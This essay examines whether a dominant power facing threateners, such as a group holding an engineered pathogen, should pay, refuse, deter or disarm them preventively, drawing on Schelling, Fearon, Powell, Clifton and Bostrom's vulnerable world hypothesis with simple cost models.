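# Preventive disarmament and pervasive surveillance as alternatives to bargaining with threateners

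## The choice facing a dominant power that can be threatened

In some scenarios about advanced AI, a state, coalition, company or AI system becomes able to defeat any rival but still cannot prevent every harm a rival might do. Such a dominant power may face threateners, which are weaker actors that promise serious harm unless they get a concession. It can deal with threateners as they appear, or it can practise preventive disarmament, which means removing other actors' capacity for mass harm before they use it or threaten to use it, with or without their consent. It can do this by controlling materials, destroying weapons programmes or watching people closely enough to stop an attack.

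No such dominant power exists today, and perhaps none ever will, so this case is hypothetical. A coalition of states controls AI systems far ahead of everyone else's and could beat any army within days. Eleven people send it a message saying that they have engineered a contagious pathogen and hidden samples in several cities, and that they will release it in thirty days unless the coalition hands over a share of its computing capacity. They enclose a sealed sample, which the coalition's laboratories confirm is as dangerous as the group says. The coalition doesn't know whether the other samples exist or, if they do, where they are.

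Parts of this are less remote than the whole. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers AI-enhanced bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying weapons in the near term, because much of the work is software, the possible damage is high, and AI makes them easier to get. In one of Martin's scenarios, such weapons spread to small groups until the world is permanently vulnerable. Martin says the likelihood scores for each scenario are based on intuition.

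### Why superior strength does not remove the threat

The coalition would win any war against eleven people, but the group is not trying to win a war. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An actor uses brute force to seize, hold, disarm or block, and the amount it needs depends on the other side's strength. The power to hurt works because the victim wants to avoid pain, and the victim's strength does not reduce that power.

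For most of history this mattered less, because an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could reach the people behind it. The losing side therefore could not devastate the winner's population. Nuclear weapons changed this by letting a state devastate an enemy it has no hope of conquering. An engineered pathogen would give a similar ability to people with no army.

Prevention also has a stricter standard of success than war. An army can lose battles and still win the war, but a power that wants no release of a contagious pathogen has to stop every attempt. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

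Weaker sides have gotten their way before. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), North Vietnam coerced the United States by making victory require greater losses than Americans were willing to accept. Schelling's examples include Palestine in the late 1940s, where Jewish fighters could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to influence their decisions, and Algeria, where French troops kept trying to turn a contest of pain into a contest of strength. These cases are good evidence that superior strength does not cancel an opponent's power to hurt. But in each one the stronger side was fighting away from home and could leave, so we can infer little about how a dominant power would behave with its own cities at risk.

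The United States after the collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest example so far of a dominant power. More than two decades after the collapse, according to *Unrest Assured*, its military was still an order of magnitude more powerful than any other, and its defence budget was close to half of the world total. In September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed almost 3,000 people there. Because the hijackers weren't trying to bargain, the attack is evidence only of how much harm a small group can do to such a power.

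A coalition whose AI superiority let it design and distribute a vaccine in a week, or trace the group from its purchases, would have much less to fear. An actor that could block every attack would not face this choice at all. The threat also depends on what the dominant power values. Schelling points out that anyone who wants to exploit a capacity for hurting has to know what the adversary treasures. A pathogen gives leverage over a government that cares about its population, but it would give leverage over an AI system only if that system cared about people or needed them for something.

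### Conceding, refusing, deterring and preventing

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a simple model of the first two responses. The threatener chooses whether to commit to a threat, and the target chooses whether to be the kind of actor that gives in. Each cell lists the target's payoff first and the threatener's second. The sizes of the payoffs are only illustrative.

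| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each side plays a definite strategy. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. In the other, the target would refuse, so the threatener makes no threat. Disaster occurs when a threat meets a refusal, which can happen when each side expects the other to back down. With these numbers, a threatener who puts the chance of concession at *p* expects to gain 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A target that wants to avoid threats has to keep threateners' estimates of *p* below that level.

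Conceding usually loses the dominant power more than the threatener demanded, because it shows other people that threats work. It may not end the first threat either. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that a coercive threat needs a matching assurance that the harm will not follow if the victim complies, and that blackmailers have trouble giving one. The eleven people could take the computing capacity, keep the pathogen and make another demand next year.

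A coalition that refuses a threatener's demand concedes nothing and accepts the risk that the threat is carried out. That risk is arguably small. A rational group would not release the pathogen after a refusal, because doing so would gain it nothing and might kill its members, and the coalition can work this out beforehand. Clifton gives three reasons why this argument can fail. A threatener who expects to make more threats may carry one out for the sake of reputation. People often accept a loss to punish an offer they think is unfair, as in laboratory bargaining games. And a threatener may have given up the option of backing down, for instance by using a device that releases the pathogen automatically.

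Governments sometimes refuse to pay ransom for hostages, but less often than they promise to. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it. If governments break that promise for a single hostage, a promise to refuse when a pandemic is at stake will be hard to believe.

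Deterrence means promising to punish whoever carries out a threat. The same essay gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has, at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Alice would lose five times as much as she would without Bob's button, but Bob would also lose $1,000 more if deterrence failed. Deterrence also requires a threatener whom the coalition can find and who has something to lose. Some people may not care about their own survival, a possibility that matters a great deal in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

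To prevent is to make the harm impossible, or at least to stop it before it happens, whatever the threatener wants. This is brute force in Schelling's sense. It takes three forms, which real policies usually mix:

- denying inputs, which in the pathogen case means keeping dangerous samples, synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment or capable AI models away from people who might misuse them;
- destroying capability, by raiding the laboratory, bombing it or sabotaging the work;
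- monitoring people or sites, so that somebody notices the project and can intervene in time.

Schelling noted that force of this kind achieves only what needs no cooperation from the other side. Soldiers can burn a sample if they know where it is. If they don't, they must bargain with the group to find out. Monitoring therefore matters a great deal to the other two forms, although it cannot stop a threat by itself.

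Prevention has to start early. Once the threat arrives, it is too late to deny the threatener inputs, and the coalition has thirty days to search several cities. An effective preventive policy would have to be in place years earlier, when nobody could tell which of the many people able to make a pathogen would threaten to use it, so most of the people it restricted would never have threatened anyone. Whether removing the ability to threaten is less burdensome than answering the threat depends heavily on the weapon.

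### Extortion and the fear of attack

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. The eleven people fit this definition because they would have no reason to cause a pandemic if they did not hope to gain computing capacity.

A small state next to the coalition might hold the same pathogen. Its government announces that it will release the pathogen if the coalition invades, and asks only to be left alone. This is deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act. He explained that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, with the other side deciding whether to trigger it, while a compellent threat needs a deadline because the victim can otherwise wait.

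The two pairs of terms do not correspond exactly. A government that says "do not interfere while we take our neighbour's territory" is making a threat in deterrent form, but most people would still call it extortion. The classification depends largely on what counts as the normal course of events. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this the "default option" and admits that the notion is vague. The coalition may see its plan to inspect the small state's laboratories as normal, while the small state may see it as the beginning of an invasion.

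A dominant power can pursue disarmament without settling why an actor holds a pathogen, so the policy treats the extortionist and the frightened government alike. This has some merit, because a government that wants only to be left alone can fall, and thieves can steal samples from an owner with no bad intentions. But disarmament also takes away what may be weak actors' only protection against a power that nobody else can restrain.

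Preventive disarmament can also bring on the attack it aims to prevent. Schelling argued that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. A small state that expects inspectors next year has a reason to finish its weapon this year. The dominant power could promise to leave the state in peace once it disarms, but the promise is hard to believe because the disarmed state could not enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

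### Preventive and preemptive action

Preemptive action responds to an attack that is about to begin, while preventive action responds to a danger that may arise later. The coalition acts preemptively if it raids an apartment while the group is loading the pathogen into a sprayer, and preventively if it closes a laboratory because someone there could build such a weapon within two years. A raid ten days before the group's deadline falls somewhere between the two, and how to classify it depends on how likely the coalition thinks a release is.

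Writers on AI conflict do not always distinguish preemptive from preventive war. In a 2021 overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, used "preemptive" for an attack on a rival that is expected to gain power, citing Sparta's war against a rising Athens. By the definitions above, that war was preventive. Clifton, in a comment on the version of the agenda published under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, gives the standard account of how preventive wars start. A rising state cannot credibly promise to honour a settlement once it is stronger, so the state that expects to lose relative power sometimes fights while it still has the advantage. This can happen even when both sides know all the facts and could easily divide what they are fighting over.

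A dominant power has a reason to act preventively if a weak actor will soon be able to do great harm and cannot credibly promise never to threaten it. This is true even if the dominant power expects no rival to overtake it.

### Where the concern comes from

Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The agenda is about conflict between AI systems, or between people who use them. Clifton counts extortion, like war, as a failure to cooperate, because carrying out a threat harms the victim and usually leaves the threatener worse off too. These losses could grow as the actors become more capable. AI systems may also be better than people at committing themselves to a course of action, which would help them keep agreements and make their threats more believable.

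Clifton is cautious about the initially plausible idea that a single dominant actor makes conflict less likely, at least once it has achieved its position. Research on international relations suggests that the answer is less simple. The pathogen case is one reason to share that caution.

Most remedies in this line of research are ways of bargaining. One is the surrogate goal, where an AI system that expects threats takes on an extra goal of no real importance, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, and treats threats against the button as seriously as threats against what it cares about. If this works, threateners target the button, and a threat that is carried out does no damage. A human government would probably struggle to convince a small group with a pathogen that it cared that much about a button.

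The Center on Long-Term Risk has since taken up other subjects, and its *Research Overview* lists the personas of AI models as one of its two main agendas. The work on bargaining continues in an agenda on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines these as changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was. The research on conflict probably favours bargaining partly because much of it concerns AI systems of roughly comparable power, which could not simply disarm each other. It barely discusses disarmament. The closest passage is in the 2020 agenda's questions about transparency, where Clifton remarks that a country carefully monitoring another would probably detect an effort to build a doomsday device.

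## When removing a weapon costs less than answering a threat

A dominant power that can disarm a weak actor still has to decide whether doing so is worth the cost, since paying the threatener or ignoring it might be cheaper. Political scientists have long studied the closely related question of why states fight when both sides could save lives and money by agreeing on terms beforehand.

### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

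The standard account starts from an example in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or they can go to war. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal. Suppose a weak actor would win a war with probability *p*, and the harm from fighting would be *a* for the weak actor and *b* for the dominant power, both measured as shares of what they are disputing. Then both would rather accept any deal that gives the weak actor a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than fight. Even if the weak actor has no chance of winning, so that *p* is zero, its ability to inflict harm, which Schelling called the power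 to hurt, means the dominant power would rather concede anything up to *b* than fight.

Fearon's result requires only that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide what they are disputing. Even when they cannot divide the prize, the parties can usually reach a deal by taking turns, paying compensation or drawing lots. Mafia families apparently avoided some wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

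Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that if a state knows exactly what concession its adversary would accept instead of war, and the deal will last, making that concession is better than fighting, however large it is. The adversary gets the same value either way, so the state that concedes keeps whatever the war would have destroyed. On this reasoning alone, a dominant power would never disarm anyone by force.

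One reason states miss such deals is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Before their war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia that its forces were good. Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. The eleven people with the pathogen have the same difficulty. They could prove that the hidden samples exist by revealing their location, but then the coalition would collect them.

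### When power is about to shift

A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem. Suppose a rising state and a declining state are disputing a territory. A war would destroy a fifth of its value, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state has a 20% chance of winning this year and a 60% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the territory's original value. If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war and would insist on at least that much in any settlement, leaving the declining state with at most 0.52. If both states care mainly about the long run, the declining state does better by attacking this year, unless it can trust the rising state to ask for less.

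Powell gives the general condition for patient states as

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war destroys. In words, attacking now pays when the expected shift in power, applied to whatever survives the fighting, is larger than the cost of the war. If a war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift has to be more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys only a hundredth, a shift of slightly more than one point is enough. Wars against much weaker opponents are often cheap for the stronger side, so a dominant power may find that quite small shifts meet the condition.

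In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans even if it never attacked. Fearon thinks this worry made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

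Fearon and Powell both describe a rising state that becomes more likely to win. The eleven people will never be likely to beat the coalition. What changes when they get the pathogen is the cost of fighting them, and a small change to Fearon's model covers this. Let *c*₁ be the cost to the coalition of a fight now and *c*₂ the cost of a fight next year, when the group is armed. The armed group can demand concessions worth up to *c*₂ in total, since the coalition would rather pay that than fight. If δ is the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of cost a year from now, then waiting costs δ*c*₂, and prevention is cheaper when

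*c*₁ < δ*c*₂.

Suppose a raid now costs 30, a fight next year would cost 500, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Waiting then costs 0.95 × 500 = 475, far more than the raid. This calculation assumes the coalition knows the weapon is coming and the group will get the best possible terms. Either assumption may be false, in which case the calculation makes prevention look better than it is.

The group's demand for computing capacity is another difficulty because the capacity might help it make further threats. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. A damaging war followed. In Powell's version, however, states can go on trading small concessions that each shift the balance a little without fighting, and war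 is certain only when a single concession would shift it by a large amount, at least *d*/(1 − *d*). Handing over a little computing capacity might therefore be tolerable, but handing over enough to design a second pathogen would not be.

Prevention can be rational even if power is not shifting. A state that deters an enemy must keep paying for the forces that do so, and Powell shows that it may prefer to fight once if that costs less than staying on guard forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that the indefinite expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war "or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, and the Soviet Union collapsed without one, so a state can be very wrong when it expects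 to pay for deterrence forever.

These conditions predict war more often than it happens. One reason, according to *Peaceful Uncertainty*, is that in the models states can foresee shifts in power, while real states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. When the model includes this uncertainty, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

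Writers disagree about how much this matters for AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the probability low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent someone else's, and a state with such a monopoly would be roughly in the position of a dominant power.

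### Arming in secret

In the models above, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it. The weak state knows that it would be attacked before it could finish a weapon, so it doesn't try to build one, and there is no war.

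If the stronger state cannot see whether the weak state has decided to build the weapon, the weak state may be tempted to build it secretly and reveal it when it is too late to stop. The stronger state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the weak state is building the weapon.

A dominant power therefore has reason to monitor well, since it would seldom need to attack a weapons project if it could see every one. A state needs a large plant to enrich uranium, but a group may be able to engineer a pathogen in a laboratory that looks like many others. A promise to attack deters such small, hard-to-see projects least, and an attack on them is most likely to hit the wrong people.

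### A simple extortion model

The following illustrative model compares three responses to a single threat. Its numbers are not estimates of anything real.

A threatener demands a yearly concession worth *D* and will do harm *H* if it carries out its threat. If the dominant power concedes every year, starting now, the total cost in today's terms is *D*/(1 − δ), where δ is the yearly discount factor. If it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability *q*, so the expected cost is *qH*. Attacking costs *K* and removes the weapon with probability *s*. If the attack fails, the threatener retaliates with probability *r*, so the expected cost of attacking is *K* + (1 − *s*)*rH*.

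Let *H* be 1,000, *D* be 5, δ be 0.95, *K* be 30 and *r* be 0.5.

| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every year | 5 / 0.05 | 100 |
| Refuse, if *q* is 2% | 0.02 × 1,000 | 20 |
| Refuse, if *q* is 20% | 0.2 × 1,000 | 200 |
| Disarm, if *s* is 0.9 | 30 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 | 80 |
| Disarm, if *s* is 0.8 | 30 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 | 130 |

Disarming costs less than paying if its success rate is 0.9, but more if the rate is 0.8. The break-even point is 0.86, so a fairly small error in estimating the attack's chances is enough to reverse the decision. At a success rate of 0.9, disarming also costs less than refusing if *q* is above 8%. Refusing is the best of the three responses if the threat is probably a bluff (*q* = 2%) and the worst if it is fairly serious (*q* = 20%).

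Disarming is better than refusing only when *q* is greater than *K*/*H* + (1 − *s*)*r*. The last term is the chance that the attack leads to the harm. People who would not have released a pathogen after a refusal might well release it after soldiers break in, so *r* may be much larger than *q*.

In this model, a more harmful weapon often doesn't strengthen the case for removing it. If *H* rises to 10,000 and the demand stays the same, paying still means a loss of 100, while disarming with a 0.9 chance of success means an expected loss of 530. The attack would have to succeed about 98.6% of the time to bring that loss down to 100. But a threatener with a worse weapon would probably demand more, which would strengthen the case for disarming again.

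Disarmament is harder when there are several targets. If the dominant power attacks 20 independent targets and has a 90% chance of disarming each, its chance of disarming all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With *r* at 0.5, the chance that at least one survivor retaliates is about 64%. Even one group can be several targets. If the eleven people have hidden samples in five cities and the coalition has a 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all five is 59%, and the expected cost of disarming rises to about 235 even if the raids cost no more in total. Real attempts would not be independent, because one raid may warn everyone else and one intelligence error may spoil every raid.

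The model understates the cost of paying or refusing because it ignores the risk of leaving the weapon in place. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the pathogen escapes by accident or that somebody steals and uses it. This adds up to about 168 to the cost of paying or refusing, but only about 8 to the cost of disarming, because most attacks to remove the weapon succeed. Disarming, at about 88, would then cost much less than either alternative. This persistent risk is probably the best reason for a dominant power to remove a weapon instead of managing its owner, and it has little to do with extortion.

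### How each policy changes the threats that arrive

The model treats one threat in isolation, and all its quantities depend on what people expect the dominant power to do.

Payment attracts new threateners. If paying one group brings forward one imitator a year later, and the dominant power pays the imitator too, the cost almost doubles, from 100 to 195. That is more than the cost of disarming the first group, even at the lower success rate. Payment also doesn't reliably buy safety. The security magazine Intersec (2019) reports that in some places with a high risk of kidnapping, local people pay a regular fee to the likely kidnappers, known in one place as "the vaccine". A foreign firm that pays has no assurance that a local strongman who answers to nobody won't kidnap its staff anyway. Strongmen do have some reason to keep the bargain, because attracting businesses they can tax for years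 is more profitable than ransoming an occasional visitor.

A firm policy of refusal may deter threats. If 20 groups would threaten a dominant power that might pay, and only two would threaten one that never pays, then at *q* = 2% the policy reduces the expected cost of refusing from 400 to 40. The groups that still make threats are probably the ones most willing to carry them out, so *q* would rise as the number of threats fell. The policy could still cost far less than either paying or disarming everybody.

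The theory of preventive war supports this. Fearon remarks that if the declining state could commit to fighting next year instead of accepting the rising state's larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would not need to attack this year. Committing to refuse threats is therefore an alternative to preventive disarmament as well as to giving in. A dominant power that nobody can blackmail loses much less when a weak actor acquires a weapon.

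The commitment is hard to make believable. Once a threat is real, a power that would lose 200 by refusing and 100 by paying has an obvious reason to pay this once. States have sometimes fought wars to avoid seeming ready to make concessions, and Fearon mentions that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Even a perfectly credible refusal deters only people who make threats to get something. It doesn't prevent accidents or thefts, or stop people who want the harm for its own sake.

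A policy of disarmament gives weak actors reasons to hurry or strike first, like the small state that expects inspectors. Haste reduces the time in which an attack would still be preventive. The policy also gives them reasons to hide and disperse their weapons, which reduces *s*. U.S. conduct as the only great power has probably encouraged all of these responses. *Unrest Assured* counts four interstate wars that the country fought in the two decades or so after the Cold War, over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq. None of its opponents had nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, is on the article's list of states able to deter the United States.

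In Powell's model, attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, being attacked lowers it by *f*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. No peaceful division is safe from attack when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, this happens when *f* is above 12.5 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war on their own, and observes that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. For weapons of mass harm, the incentive to strike first probably depends on what the owner expects to lose. Extortionists who expect a raid gain little by releasing a pathogen early and lose their only means of bargaining. Rulers who expect the dominant power to remove and perhaps kill them have less to lose, and might use part of their arsenal to make it stop.

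Some weak actors may respond by giving up the weapon. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit or transfer the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. But the dominant power must be able to see that the state has done so, which brings back the problem that Debs and Monteiro describe.

The extortion model gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a dominant power would want before attacking. Suppose it only suspects a group of building the weapon, and expects to pay the group 100 if it waits and the group is armed. An attack costs 30 whether or not the weapon exists, plus a further expected loss of 50 if it does. Attacking is then cheaper than waiting if the probability that the group is arming is above 60%. If AI reduced the cost of the attack, *K*, from 30 to 5, the threshold would fall to 10%, and at that level of suspicion nine out of ten targets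 would be innocent. The calculation counts only costs to the dominant power. Better means of attack could therefore lead to more attacks on people who have no weapon, unless the evidence improved as well.

### What overwhelming superiority would have to achieve

A defender of preventive disarmament can reply that these numbers are too pessimistic. A power with vastly better AI might find nearly every weapon and seize it before its owner could react, which would put *s* close to one and *r* close to zero. At *s* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.1, disarming costs 31, almost all of it from carrying out the attack.

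Fearon's chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines a version of this claim. It asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined broadly enough to include superintelligence, would let a state disarm a nuclear-armed adversary. Fearon thinks this is unlikely because the attacker would have only one attempt, could not test it under real conditions, and would need an enormous number of things to go right. The weaker side also has many countermeasures that do not require AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Its generals can choose a plan by tossing coins in a private room, which no amount of intelligence can predict without information about the toss. It can also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs into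 countries that try hard to keep them out.

Fearon's example of a weak state that is safe in this way is North Korea, whose population is 7% of the United States'. Having thousands more warheads than North Korea has not given the United States any noticeable ability to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. This is good evidence about conventional and nuclear superiority but weaker evidence about AI superiority, which the United States has not had to the degree assumed in the reply. Still, several of Fearon's points concern missing information and would apply to an attacker of any intelligence.

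The argument applies less directly to small groups. Eleven people do not have an army, a protected command system or years of practice at hiding from foreign intelligence services, and they may have left a trail of purchases and messages. But a vial is much easier to hide than a missile, and someone who keeps one sample can grow more.

For *s* to be close to one, the coalition would have to know about every sample, including any that its owners never mentioned in a message or bought equipment for. It would also have to reach them all before a warning could spread, and be able to confirm afterwards that none remained. For *r* to be close to zero, anyone who escaped would have to be unable or unwilling to release what they had left, and there could be no automatic devices or unidentified accomplices to release it for them. A coalition that met these requirements would probably have been watching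 a great many people for a long time before the threat arrived.

AI might also increase the number of targets. Fearon expects AGI to make it easier for individuals and small groups to get biological and chemical weapons, and he expects this to be one of its most serious effects. To have a 90% chance of disarming all of 20 independent targets, a dominant power needs a success rate of about 99.5% against each. For 200 targets it needs about 99.95%, so its superiority would have to improve faster than the weapons spread.

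Mistaken beliefs about *s* can do damage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they think the technology can do. A dominant power that believes its success rate is 0.9 when it is really 0.8 will attack when it would have done better to pay. A weak state that wrongly believes its weapons will soon be useless may use them while it can, a danger that Miles Brundage raises in the same collection.

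Some kinds of superiority would favour refusing over disarming. If the coalition could produce a vaccine fast enough to cut the damage from a release to a tenth, *H* would fall from 1,000 to 100. Refusing would then cost 20 even if the threatener had a 20% chance of carrying out the threat, while disarming with a 90% chance of success would cost 35.

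## The vulnerable world hypothesis and actors who cannot be deterred

Everyone in the extortion model wants a concession. People who want destruction for its own sake may send no demand, and a dominant power can neither buy them off nor deter them by threatening punishment. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the main argument that a small number of such people could make prevention necessary. According to the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell arguably gave an early version of it in a 1945 address to the House of Lords about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave it its precise form.

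### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology once they have invented it.

Nick Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. But suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, anyone could have set one off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would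 have spread the secret. If the U.S. government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently.

A ban on glass would have done little better, since people would have hidden some and fragments would have remained for years. In Bostrom's thought experiment, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. Governments respond with paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

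### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
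- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression cut world output by 15% at most, and the world recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to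 outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures. He thinks even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Easy destruction and incentives to strike first

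A Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if each use is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. That technology might not qualify, since most cities would probably escape destruction. A technology that let the same team make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release would qualify, and he expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The eleven people who threaten the coalition are close to this second case.

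Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not survive, even if they did not coordinate and none of them could devastate it alone. Access matters as much as motive. If only 100,000 people could use the technology, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to, the chance that even one of them wanted to would be about 10%.

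In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, even if their motives are ordinary. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, partly because submarines were so hard to find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a different history in which submarines were easy to track, one explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would have suffered relatively little damage, so each would have had good reason to fear the other and attack. This is an extreme case of the first-strike advantage in Powell's model. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, AI and drones already threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small nuclear arsenals.

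Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligent AI as another possible example. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take more risk.

The other two types have less to do with threateners. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating, as would happen if global warming were several times worse than it is. A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that well-coordinated people would choose to use. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how experts can miss such a danger. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because its designers wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not react.

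### Why restricting technology and changing motives are not enough

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance.

Stopping all technological development would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours narrower restraint. People could avoid work on laser methods of enriching uranium, which might make bombs easier to build, and speed up work on protective technologies such as systems for monitoring disease outbreaks. He calls this differential technological development. It gains time, but does not solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence even when both technologies are mature.

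Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

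A simple calculation gives the same range. Let *R* be the number of people in the residual, and let *T* be the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization. If *T* is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000, the chance that *R* is at least *T* is proportional to log *R*. Halving *R* then removes a fraction of the risk equal to

log 2 / log *R*

which is 10% if the residual contains 1,000 people and 5% if it contains a million. For a residual of 8,000 it is about 8%. Even a programme that won over 99% of those 8,000 people would remove only about half of the risk, since in many of the possible cases the remaining 80 would be enough.

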